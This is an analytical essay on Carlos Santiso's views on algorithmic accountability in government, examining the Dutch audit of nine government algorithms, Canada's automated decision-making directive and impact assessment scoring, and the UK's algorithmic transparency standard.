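# Carlos Santiso on Algorithmic Accountability and Transparency in Government

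## Carlos Santiso and his writing on algorithms in government

Carlos Santiso, a public governance specialist from France and Spain, has worked for aid agencies, development banks and, since about 2022, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. His work there includes algorithmic accountability in government, which means making those who build, buy or use an algorithm answerable for its effects. An algorithm here is any set of instructions a computer uses to turn information about a person or a case into a result, such as a fixed formula for a pension or a statistical model trained on thousands of earlier files. Santiso holds that governments using such systems face a higher standard of transparency and accountability than companies do, and that auditors, rule-makers and the agencies running the systems should work out together how to meet it.

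Santiso worked on corruption and weak institutions before he turned to algorithms. According to *Carlos Santiso*, a World Economic Forum biography, he started in the French prime minister's office in 1995, spent four years at International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, and later advised the British aid ministry on governance. He managed governance work at the African Development Bank from 2007 to 2011, then moved to the Inter-American Development Bank in Washington, where he stayed until 2018. An older World Economic Forum biography says he first managed that bank's division on the institutional capacity of the state, then led its division on innovation in citizen services. In September 2018 he became director for digital innovation in government at CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, in Bogotá.

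Santiso headed the OECD's division for digital, innovative and open government, and several online profiles still give him that title, but they are out of date. AOC's *The service Representa obtains the 1-star Accessibility Seal*, a bulletin from a Catalan public consortium, announced him as head of division for a talk in March 2025. By the end of that year, Global Government Forum's *2025 On Demand*, a programme of conference sessions, listed him as Senior Adviser on Digital Government and Artificial Intelligence in Government. The Parliament's *GovTech’s World Congress Heads to Madrid* (2026) gave him nearly the same title in late March 2026. He probably still holds the adviser's post in December 2026, but the March article is the latest dated evidence. The OECD's digital government work has meanwhile moved to another division. The credits of *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (Berryhill,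 Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) name an acting head of that division and do not mention Santiso.

### What he wrote and what others wrote

Many people work on OECD reports, and member governments comment on the drafts, so a sentence in one is weak evidence of what Santiso thinks, even when he headed the responsible division. It helps to separate his own words from the work he supervised.

Santiso wrote an essay, *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, for the website of the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. It grew out of a conference in Brussels on 22 June. The essay gives no year but appears to date from 2022, because Santiso mentions his "new team at the OECD", describes the European Union's AI Act as still under discussion, and calls a March 2022 report recent. A Colombian agency reposted the essay under the same title, credited Santiso as the author, and linked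 to another copy published by Global Government Forum.

He has also given interviews, including one in 2020 while at CAF. In 2023 he discussed governments as both consumers and regulators of AI in *Unleashing the power of AI*, an episode of Oxford Policy Pod, a student podcast from Oxford's school of government. The episode's notes list innovation, transparency and inclusion among the subjects.

Santiso's involvement in the institutional reports varies. OECD (2022), the joint report with CAF on AI in the public sector of Latin America and the Caribbean, credits him with "guidance, contributions and input". He was still at CAF then, and the project depended on CAF's support. He praises the report's findings in the essay a few months later, but his praise adds little independent support because he helped to shape the report.

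Ubaldi and Zapata wrote *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) under Santiso's supervision. His profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Carlos Santiso*, lists one publication, a short item presenting that paper, which makes it easy to credit him with the paper by mistake. His division coordinated the OECD's 2025 report on AI in government under his direction. Berryhill, Zapata and colleagues drafted the chapters, with several dozen contributors from across the organisation.

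It is hard to establish how much Santiso has published under his name on algorithms in particular. The World Economic Forum says he has written extensively on the related subjects of digital transformation, public governance and anticorruption, and articles from his years at the two Latin American banks, some of them in Spanish, may also be relevant. The essay's section on accountability is fewer than 600 words, about a quarter of the whole, and consists largely of examples from other countries. The essay is a conference reflection by an official who was also looking for partners, so it should carry only limited weight.

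### How a public algorithm reaches a decision

An invented benefit claim shows what is at stake. Ana, a part-time cleaner, applies to her city for help with the rent. She fills in an online form, and the city's system adds her tax and address records. A formula compares her income and rent with the legal limits and finds that she qualifies. A second program, a statistical model trained on earlier claims, scores her claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of error or fraud. The city pays claims that score below 70 the same day and sends the rest to an official. Ana's claim scores 74, so she waits six weeks for her money.

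That is an automated decision, an official decision made wholly or partly by a computer system. It counts as one even though an official handled the last step, because the score determined whose payment stopped.

Ana may never learn why. In its letter, the city mentions a routine review, the official sees a number without reasons, and the company that sold the model treats its workings as a trade secret. Her case lacks both explainability and algorithmic transparency. Explainability is the degree to which the city can give a person an understandable reason for an algorithm's result. Algorithmic transparency means giving people inside or outside government access to information about an algorithm so that they can assess it. A city can provide one without the other. It could publish the whole program without helping Ana understand her score of 74, or it could tell her that a gap between her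 declared and taxed income raised the score without telling the public how often the model is wrong. Some governments keep an algorithm register, a list of the algorithms they use with information on each. If the public can read it, Ana can at least find out that the model exists.

Bias, a systematic error in data or a model that treats some groups unfairly, can enter well before a claimant applies. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 claimants, with an error in one claim in twenty. In past years inspectors checked 400 claims in the first district and 100 in the second, so they found 20 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If the city trains its model on all 2,000 files and counts every unchecked claim as clean, the error rate appears to be 2 per cent in the first district and 0.5 per cent in the second. The model then rates people in the first district as four times the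 risk, although they make mistakes equally often. Removing addresses from the data may not fix this, since a claimant's rent or employer can still reveal the district. The skew also tends to grow, because inspectors follow the high scores back to the first district and find more errors there, which go into the next round of training.

The remaining safeguard is human oversight, meaning an official's power and ability to check, change or stop an automated decision. Many honest claimants may depend on it. If the city receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones, it flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. About three in four people under suspicion have then done nothing wrong. An official with time and access to the model's reasons could clear most of them. But an official who has ten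 minutes per file, no access to the reasons, and a manager who questions every departure from the score has the power to overrule the model but lacks the ability, and will usually go along with it.

Governments have tools for catching these faults. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of a system's likely effects, normally carried out by an agency before it uses the system. A good one would have covered where the training data came from. An algorithm audit is a check of a system against set criteria by someone who did not build it. A country's independent public auditor, known as a supreme audit institution (a court of audit, for example), can do this with legal powers that journalists and academics do not have.

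### Governments as users, and the higher bar

Santiso begins the essay by complaining that debate on AI tends to treat governments as regulators, conveners or financiers, when they are also "prime users" of the technology. He expects large gains from that use: cheaper administration through automation, better policy through prediction, and services tailored to each person. He is enthusiastic about governments using AI, and he presents accountability as a condition for getting those gains.

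Later data support the premise about use. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 OECD countries used AI in at least one area of government by 2026, with the strongest uptake in internal processes and public services. The figure doesn't show how much each country uses AI, since a country with a single chatbot counts the same as one with hundreds of systems. The same chapter reports that governments' internal lists of their AI uses are limited, which constrains transparency.

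Santiso writes in the OECD essay that governments "face a higher bar in terms of transparency and accountability" than the private sector. He states this as a fact and does not argue for it. He borrows his definition of accountability from three organisations that work on technology and open government: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership. Under this definition, those who build, procure and use algorithms are "eventually answerable for their impacts". That covers both Ana's city and its supplier, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so an answer could arrive years after her rent was due.

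He comes closest to a justification at the end of the section, where he warns that without action, governments will lack citizens' trust and expose themselves to major risks once problems come to light, and the long-term legitimacy of public-sector AI will suffer. These are reasons for a government to act, but they don't show that it owes more than a company does, because a bank also loses customers' trust when its model makes mistakes. An appeal to trust can also count against openness, because revealing faults that nobody knew about can lower trust, at least for a while, and a cynical minister might conclude that silence serves legitimacy better.

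Public law and political theory offer stronger grounds, though Santiso does not set them out in the essay. Ana cannot take her claim to another city hall, whereas an unhappy customer can often change banks. The state can also demand her records, recover money from her and penalise her. It acts in her name and with her taxes, and it has duties to treat like cases alike and, in many legal systems, to give reasons for its decisions. On this view, an unexplained refusal wrongs Ana even if no one finds out and public trust stays high.

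These grounds do not neatly separate public from private bodies. A bank that refuses a mortgage, or a dominant platform that closes a trader's account, may leave the person with as little choice as Ana has, while a public library that recommends novels by algorithm compels no one. If lack of choice and the power to harm raise the standard, it should depend on the kind of decision being made, so some companies should meet it and some government systems need not. If acting in the public's name raises it, even the library owes its readers a short account. Santiso does not choose between these readings, but the choice determines whether a government should document every system it runs or only those that affect people's rights and money.

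The city could meet a higher standard without publishing everything. If it disclosed exactly which answers raise a fraud score, dishonest applicants could adjust theirs. It could still publish the model's purpose, data sources and error rates, tell Ana the reasons in her case, and let an auditor examine the model's full workings.

Whether it can do so depends partly on what it bought. The last part of Santiso's essay covers what he calls the three Ps (people, partnerships and procurement). He urges governments to buy more flexibly and to work with "govtech" start-ups, young companies that sell technology to the public sector. Buying this way can make the higher bar harder to meet, because a city that buys a model quickly from a small supplier may find that it has no right to inspect the model and no one on staff who could. On staffing, Santiso writes that outside expertise needs matching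 expertise inside government, and he wants training for public servants generally. He calls procurement a way to align products with society's values, but he does not mention contract terms, such as a right of access for auditors, that would bind the supplier to the standard the city has to meet.

Santiso assigns the job of enforcing that standard to an "accountability ecosystem" of ombudspersons, public and internal auditors, rule-making bodies and the agencies that design and run the systems. These groups have often had an uneasy relationship and rarely worked together. His main proposal is that they begin to do so, with auditors included.

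## The Dutch audit of nine algorithms and the role of public auditors

Santiso makes this proposal under the heading "Bring in the auditors". He links the uneasy relations among the five groups, from ombudspersons to the agencies that run the systems, to a wider dispute over how to balance innovation against regulation. He thinks new technology and richer data are prompting a rethink of the groups' roles. He does not specify in the OECD essay what form cooperation should take. An auditor could comment on a system before its launch, agree on test criteria with the agencies, or share findings with an ombudsperson who handles complaints. Each would strain the auditor's independence in a different way.

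The Dutch example is the only one Santiso lists that comes with test results. He reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit found six of nine government algorithms did not meet basic requirements. The count is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to.

### How the Court chose and tested the nine

The criteria come from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The auditors drew up a framework for that study in consultation with many government organisations, because the government had none of its own. They applied it a year later in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), published under the Court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer. To find algorithms to audit, they started from their 2021 inventory and added cases from press reports, the national ombudsman and other sources. They picked systems with a large effect on people or businesses and a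 high chance of improper use, and sought a range of policy fields and technical types. They left out pilots and systems no longer in use.

The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles apply to all four. The auditors asked, for example, whether the agency had set a purpose for the algorithm, whether anyone had checked it for bias, and who could change the code.

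Scoring took three steps. First, the auditors used documents and interviews to rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard meant high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. Finally, they gave an overall verdict, which was a fail if the remaining risk was high on even one of the main points. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency failed, although it said the auditors had rated its governance and its model and data as fully effective.

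| Agency | What the algorithm does | Result | Main defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Links traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Passed | None |
| Driver testing office | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed | None |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores the risk in firms' claims for COVID-19 support | Failed | IT controls |
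| Benefits department | Helps assess claims for housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess claims for the state pension | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment; weak IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Poor agreements with its contractor; weak IT controls |
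| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed | No view of the supplier's model; no privacy assessment |

All three systems that passed are technically simple. The six that failed were four other simple systems and two complex ones, the photo checker and the police's learning model. None of the nine was both complex and able to decide cases by itself, so the audit offers little guidance on whether a learning model that grants benefits would pass.

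Poor access control was the most common defect. Six of the nine organisations did not know whether only the right staff could reach the data or change the algorithm. The Court had reported such weaknesses in government IT for years, so they are not limited to algorithms, but the stakes can be high. The system that contains the housing-benefit rules calculates 15.8 billion euros in benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

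Most of the agencies did not check for bias and generally lacked the expertise to do so. Staff at the identity office did not know which features of a photograph the supplier's model used, and could not tell whether it rejected some groups' pictures more often. The auditors gained access to the models in most cases and could broadly understand how they worked, but the public had much less information.

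Santiso writes that the failures exposed the government to "major security and bias risks", which is fair as a statement about risk. The Court could not rule out bias because agencies had often not checked for it, but it did not measure how many people had received wrong decisions.

The result of six failures out of nine also cannot be used as a failure rate for the Dutch government. The auditors deliberately looked for risky cases, and they warned against drawing general conclusions about processes, organisations or central government as a whole. Choosing risky cases probably raised the share of failures, while leaving out abandoned systems lowered it. The benefits department, for example, had already dropped a model whose use of nationality the data protection authority judged discriminatory. Even if the nine had been chosen at random, the estimate would be imprecise. With six failures,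 a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 30 to 93 per cent.

### From failed test to remedy

The agencies' replies appear in *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), a letter from the interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK). Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, had asked the departments to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether the six systems could stay in use during repairs. All six stayed in use, on assurances from within the organisations that the Court had criticised.

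The identity office accepted the findings on its safeguards. It reported that it had since carried out a privacy assessment and that its supplier could no longer change the model without its knowledge, but it did not mention testing whether the model treated groups differently. The Social Insurance Bank objected that the auditors had judged a simple set of rules by criteria meant mainly for self-learning systems. The benefits department pointed to general safeguards for its computing environment, although the auditors thought algorithms needed specific ones. The migration directorate called its risks acceptable and promised full compliance with the government's security standard by the end of 2022.

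The police objected most strongly. Their Criminality Anticipation System (CAS) used past records to forecast crime by area. The auditors feared the same feedback loop described earlier for benefit claims, here starting with heavier police checks in some neighbourhoods. The police replied that CAS carried little risk because it made no decisions about individuals. They also said the Court had applied the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, when a separate Dutch law governs police data. They did agree to block certain data on arrival instead of removing it later.

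In a written answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the minister addressed the legal point by saying that nobody could predict the result of a test against the police data law. The objection has some merit on privacy, but the bias check was missing regardless of which privacy law applied. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" and urged the responsible minister to press both to address the risks.

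The police kept using CAS for more than two years after the failed test before retiring it. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, the justice minister, Van Weel (2026), told parliament that the police had begun a stricter internal review of their algorithms about a year and a half earlier. The minister said that CAS fell short of current standards and that its benefits, which had never been clear, did not justify the work of fixing it. The audit may have contributed to the decision, but the minister did not mention it.

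Van Weel added that the crime data came from reports by citizens and businesses. That would weaken the feedback loop, though people may report crime more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. He said the police had received no signs of actual discrimination, but the system had not been checked for bias, so this is limited reassurance.

### Later Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) is a broader inventory of AI systems. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), the government was using or had tried 433 systems and had not properly assessed the dangers of about half. The police were the largest user, with 23. The "about half" figure gives a better national picture than the six of nine from the algorithm audit, but it counts missing assessments, and a system without one may still work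 well. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes and had no direct effect on the public.

In May 2026 the auditors returned to the police with the same framework. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers iTrechter, a system that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A prosecutor must approve each search profile beforehand, and no profile may run longer than a year. But the police had not carried out the privacy assessment the law requires. They also did not track what the system's alerts led to for the motorway team the auditors studied, so nobody could say how often the alerts were right.

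In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the Court said that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages one group more than others. For about half the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data they used. Four years after CAS failed, the police again lacked a privacy assessment and adequate protection against bias. Auditors can evidently find such gaps, but the police had not applied the lesson to another system. In the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), the Court also called that month for improvements to the algorithm Customs uses for export checks.

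### The American framework and the Spanish agency

Santiso also cites the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 2021 framework groups good practice under governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions and audit procedures for each. An agency can use the questions while it builds a system, and an auditor can use them afterwards. The framework overlaps heavily with the Dutch one. GAO can seek records and publish recommendations, but it cannot order an agency to switch a system off. Santiso does not name any system tested with the GAO framework, so the framework is weaker evidence than the Dutch audit.

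Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, is a regulator. Santiso described it as independent while Spain was still creating it, but the government later attached it to the ministry for digital affairs. According to Berryhill and colleagues, AESIA is responsible for the ethical and safe use of AI by public and private bodies. It drafts guidelines and legislation for AI in public services and publishes guidance on the EU's AI Act.

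The Act also gives national supervisors powers that auditors usually lack, such as requiring a supplier to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. But each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, and most of the Act's provisions did not yet apply in early 2026. AESIA's role in guidance and supervision is well documented, but the penalty it could impose on a Spanish ministry today is less certain.

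### Can auditors help early and still judge independently?

An auditor that helps design a system must later judge work that is partly its own, and reporting a serious fault would mean admitting some responsibility for it. The Dutch arrangements come fairly close to this. In its reply to the first study, the Dutch government (2021) said that it was working with the Court and the central internal audit service to turn the framework into quality requirements. According to later answers in the Tweede Kamer, the government was basing its own rules for using algorithms partly on elements of the auditors' frameworks. If the Court then tests agencies against rules derived from its own list, everyone may miss a risk that the list omits.

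The best reply is to distinguish advice on general criteria from advice on particular systems. Auditors can publish what they will test, provided they take no part in choosing an agency's data, model or cut-off score. Internal auditors already work for the organisation and can give closer advice, leaving the supreme audit institution free to judge the result. The Court's conduct gives this reply some support, because it had consulted government organisations about the criteria and still failed six systems and publicly criticised two of the agencies.

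The timing of audits is a harder problem. The Court's selection rule excluded pilots, so every system it tested was already affecting people. An outside audit of a Dutch student finance algorithm came even later, after the algorithm had assigned risk scores to students from 2012 to 2023. Holstege (2025) and six co-authors conducted that audit with the responsible agency, covering more than 250,000 students and using a method that looks for bias without data on protected groups. Such a method could help agencies that cannot lawfully collect those data, and nothing prevents them from trying it before launch.

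Auditors can also act early by publishing their questions, as the Court did, so that agencies can test themselves. But a warning achieves little if nobody has to act on it. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported on Oxrec, an algorithm that estimates offenders' risk of reoffending. Researchers told the justice ministry in 2020 that its use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. The ministry thought the scientific evidence justified using neighbourhood and income. Inspectors have since found errors in the system. They considered the most serious to be its underestimation of reoffending risk, which is a different fault from the one the researchers had raised.

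Someone therefore needs the power to delay or stop a system. If auditors held it, they would share responsibility for every system they allowed, and the independence problem would return. A minister or regulator is better placed to hold this power, with auditors checking its use. Stopping a system also has drawbacks. The Court noted that without algorithms officials must do more work by hand and may miss misuse of public money, and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency warned that switching off its model would leave firms waiting for COVID-19 support. Santiso's five groups could divide these tasks, but he does not say which group should do what.

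Figures from Berryhill and colleagues suggest that most governments have bodies to govern AI but few have routine checks. Of 36 OECD countries, 30 have at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector. Only 12 have internal review committees for AI, and 11 conduct audits after deployment. In a separate count, 30 countries have a regulatory oversight body or an ethics advisory body for AI. Of these, 27 have bodies that write procedural guidance, while auditing and enforcement are less common.

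Some existing checks may be weak. Berryhill and colleagues caution that a review committee's effect depends on whether it can make or enforce decisions, and that poorly designed audits can create false confidence, which they call "audit washing". The figures come from governments' own survey answers and mostly describe 2023 and 2024, so they miss newer measures. Germany and the United States did not take part, so the figures exclude GAO's work.

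## Canada's impact assessment and the United Kingdom's transparency standard

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system's likely effects and publish the result before putting it into use. The Dutch auditors, by contrast, tested systems that were already affecting people. In the OECD essay, Santiso cites the directive alongside a British standard under which public bodies describe their algorithms in a common format that anyone can read.

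### From questionnaire to impact level

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any technology, not only AI, that replaces or assists an official's judgement in a decision about a person or business, even if an official makes the final decision. In Ana's rent claim, the formula that compares her income and rent with the legal limits would be exempt because it only applies fixed legal criteria, while the program that scores her claim for fraud would be covered. The exemption would address the Dutch Social Insurance Bank's objection to being judged by criteria meant for self-learning systems. But exempting simple systems has a drawback, since the Dutch auditors found weak access controls in them too.

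The directive reaches about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover national security systems or the Canada Revenue Agency, whose founding law exempts it. It also leaves out systems that departments acquired before April 2020 and have not significantly changed since.

A department begins the assessment by completing a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add points for safeguards. The Secretariat, a central agency, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance.

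Suppose a federal department wants a machine-learning model that recommends whether to approve or refuse housing benefit claims. The last column shows the points for the department's answers, which are invented. The other figures are official.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
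| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The department divides 90 by 169 and gets 53 per cent. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) 26 to 50, Level III (high) 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) 76 and above. The model is therefore at Level III.

Safeguards can lower the level. If they earn at least 62 of the 77 points available (80 per cent), the department deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The model's risk score then falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which moves it from Level III to Level II. The deduction changes the level only for systems fairly close to a boundary, such as those with a risk score between 51 and about 59 per cent. In one published Government of Canada assessment, the deduction lowered the risk score from 54 points to 46, but these figures are not percentages, so they do not show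 whether the system changed level.

A department can also get a lower score by not knowing an answer, because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. This is cautious for a question about safeguards, since the department gets no credit, but for a question about risk it treats the unknown as harmless. Staff at the Dutch identity office did not know which features of a photograph their supplier's model used, so they could have received a low score on a question about those features.

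The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it publishes the final result. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### What each level requires

The level determines many of the department's duties. The table compares the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* with the changes the Secretariat proposed in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the June 2025 amendment.

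| Duty | April 2023 text | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is involved | Levels II to IV | All levels |
| Explanation | Level I: general explanation online. Levels II to IV: reasons to the person with any refusal | Must include how officials used the system's output |
| Peer review | One expert at Levels II and III, two at Level IV, or a journal article | Experts also review the impact assessment; no journal option |
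| Human involvement | Levels III and IV: a human makes the final decision | Levels I and II: staff can override the system |
| Approval | Level III: head of department. Level IV: Treasury Board | Levels I and II: a senior official |
| Recourse | All levels: any applicable way to challenge a decision | Must be timely, effective and easy to access |

The adopted wording may differ from the draft, but the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance does require departments to approve their updated assessments, as the draft proposed. The guidance also confirms that the requirements for peer review and human involvement still become stricter at higher levels.

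In the housing-benefit example, Level III requires an official to decide every claim and the head of the department to approve the system. Under the 2023 text, one extra safeguard point removes both duties. The notice, the reasons for a refusal, the expert review and the right to challenge remain. There is a case for lighter control of a well-protected system, but the safeguard score mostly reflects whether a process exists, so a department earns points for a documented bias test whatever the test finds.

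Two provisions address weaknesses in Ana's case. The 2023 text requires the government to retain the right to test a supplier's software and to let outsiders audit it. Santiso does not mention this kind of contract term in his remarks on procurement. The 2024 draft added a duty to record complaints and staff overrides of the system, which would show if officials almost never depart from a fraud score.

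### An unemployment benefit system at Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the department used an older questionnaire to score a real system for Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. New information about old claims creates about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the pandemic pushed the number above 1.7 million. A statistical model sorts them by whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay the same. The department can then close the claims where the benefit would stay the same, with random spot checks, and assign officers to the rest.

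The system scored 30 risk points, which put it at Level I. Questions about data, such as whether it came from several sources, accounted for 18 of them. Five questions about effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment added one point each, because the department expected "little to no impact" in every case. It justified its answers on rights and dignity with the same paragraph about reducing officers' backlog, which doesn't address either subject.

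The answer on economic interests is more informative. The department reported that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that the worst error would be to close the claim of someone who was owed more. It did not estimate how many people that would affect. The department recalculates a claim if the person asks, but the 2023 rules did not require it to give people notice at Level I, so someone who was underpaid might not know to ask.

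Some of the department's answers are hard to reconcile. It said the model would be easy to explain, but also said the model could not produce reasons for its recommendations. It took four risk points because the system connects to other IT systems, then claimed a safeguard point because the information stays in a system with no such connections. Readers can find these problems only because Canada requires the answers to be published. An expert reviewer might have caught them earlier, but Level I requires no peer review.

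Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, lists the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the federal police among the users of Canada's impact assessment process. More recent assessments include Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), which covers a tool that summarises disability benefit files, and Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025), which covers a system for issuing social insurance numbers. That system cannot reject an applicant, and an agent reviews any possible rejection.

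It is less clear whether departments assess every system they should. During the directive's third review, people consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked for a public register, stronger oversight, and better assessments that were easier to find. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* aimed to increase and verify compliance and proposed signed compliance reports, which suggests the Secretariat was not yet sure that departments were complying. According to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, published by a digital services firm, systems from before the 2025 amendment had until 24 June 2026 to comply, so the new rules have had little time to show results.

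### The Dutch alternative to a score

Santiso also mentions the Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. A team that includes managers, lawyers and technical staff discusses why the agency wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how officials will act on the output. The team then identifies the fundamental rights at stake. For each right, it considers how serious the interference is, whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would be enough, and whether the aim justifies the harm.

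The team records its reasoning instead of calculating a score. If a department tried to reduce dignity to one point and a paragraph about backlogs, a colleague would have the chance to object. But the discussion creates no fixed duties, and a team that wants the project to go ahead can persuade itself to approve it. The Canadian method's results are easier to compare across departments and harder to ignore once the level is known. An agency could sensibly use both, with the discussion supplying the reasons for the answers it scores.

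### What a British record contains

The United Kingdom launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. A public body fills in a template about an algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed record online. The record opens with a short, plain account of what the tool does and why the body uses it. A longer part for specialists names the team responsible and any supplier, and describes the model, its data and its risks. It also covers how officials use and check the output, and how people can appeal.

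The standard was voluntary at first. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it, and the requirement now also covers arm's-length bodies (public agencies operating at some distance from ministers) if they provide public services or deal directly with the public. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with people directly. Local councils are encouraged but not required to publish records, so a British city could use a system like Ana's without publishing one.

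The requirement is government policy and has no statute of its own. Public bodies can withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, including national security and law enforcement. A body can withhold the details of a fraud model and still disclose that the model exists.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by that January, almost a year after it announced the requirement. Departments have added records since then, so the total in December 2026 is higher.

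Critics can fairly object that an incomplete register gives only an appearance of openness. Someone who finds no record for a department cannot tell whether the department has no algorithmic tools, has claimed an exemption or has not filed one. Ministers can still cite the register as evidence of transparency.

Even partial disclosure helps outsiders scrutinize government. They can criticize Canada's employment insurance assessment because it is public, and a publication rule gave the British committee a standard for judging departments. This is a good reason to keep an incomplete register, but it does not help people affected by the systems missing from it. A government could narrow the gap by publishing the number of records it has withheld or not yet completed, and by letting an auditor compare the register with its internal list of systems. The comparison requires a good internal list,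 which many governments lack.

### A right to an explanation

Even a perfect register would not show Ana why her claim scored 74. In the United Kingdom, her rights would come from data protection law. Under the provisions headed *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, guidance from the data protection regulator, confirms that the data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are in force. According to a legal commentary from Chambers, the Act's safeguards require that people receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

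An official handled Ana's claim after the model scored it. She could rely on these particular safeguards only if the official simply accepted the score, because serious consideration of the file would mean the decision was not solely automated. The six-week wait for rent money would also have to count as a significant effect. The city therefore has an incentive to present a cursory check as a real one, and Ana would struggle to prove otherwise.

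LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written by London's local-government technology office with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent. It notes that other transparency and review duties often apply when these safeguards do not. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, says effective oversight depends on how an organisation designs and carries it out, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements for high-risk uses. Review by an official who has ten minutes per file and cannot see the reasons for the model's output would probably not meet either set of criteria.

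The EU is stricter than the UK about explaining automated decisions. Its Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of these decisions, according to another Chambers commentary, which calls the new British framework more permissive.

Canada's directive also covers decisions that a system only supports, so it avoids the argument about whether human review was meaningful. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit receives reasons with the refusal. But Ana's city delayed her payment without refusing it, so the Canadian rule would not guarantee her an individual explanation either, unless the delay counted as a refusal or a regulatory action.

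### Where the OECD places these safeguards

Santiso's essay lists these tools as examples. The OECD's 2025 report on AI in government, which his division coordinated under his direction, sorts such measures into three groups. Enablers, such as skills, data, funding and procurement, help governments adopt AI. Guardrails manage the risks through rules, transparency and oversight. Engagement involves the public, civil servants and other countries in how governments develop and use AI. The Canadian directive and the British standard are both guardrails.

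The report treats binding rules and non-binding guidance as complementary guardrails that should match the level of risk. It warns that laws become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy, and recommends guidance so that each agency does not have to work out its own interpretation. Its examples include a British playbook with ten principles for using AI, one of which is meaningful human control, and a binding American policy from April 2025 that requires federal agencies to update an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

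Knowing whether a rule is binding does not tell us who can enforce it. Canada's directive binds departments, but the Treasury Board decides what happens if they break it, whereas data protection law gives individuals rights they can invoke themselves. The report also suggests that governments could introduce its measures gradually, according to their capacity. That is realistic for a small administration, but a government could use the advice to justify adopting AI first and adding safeguards later.

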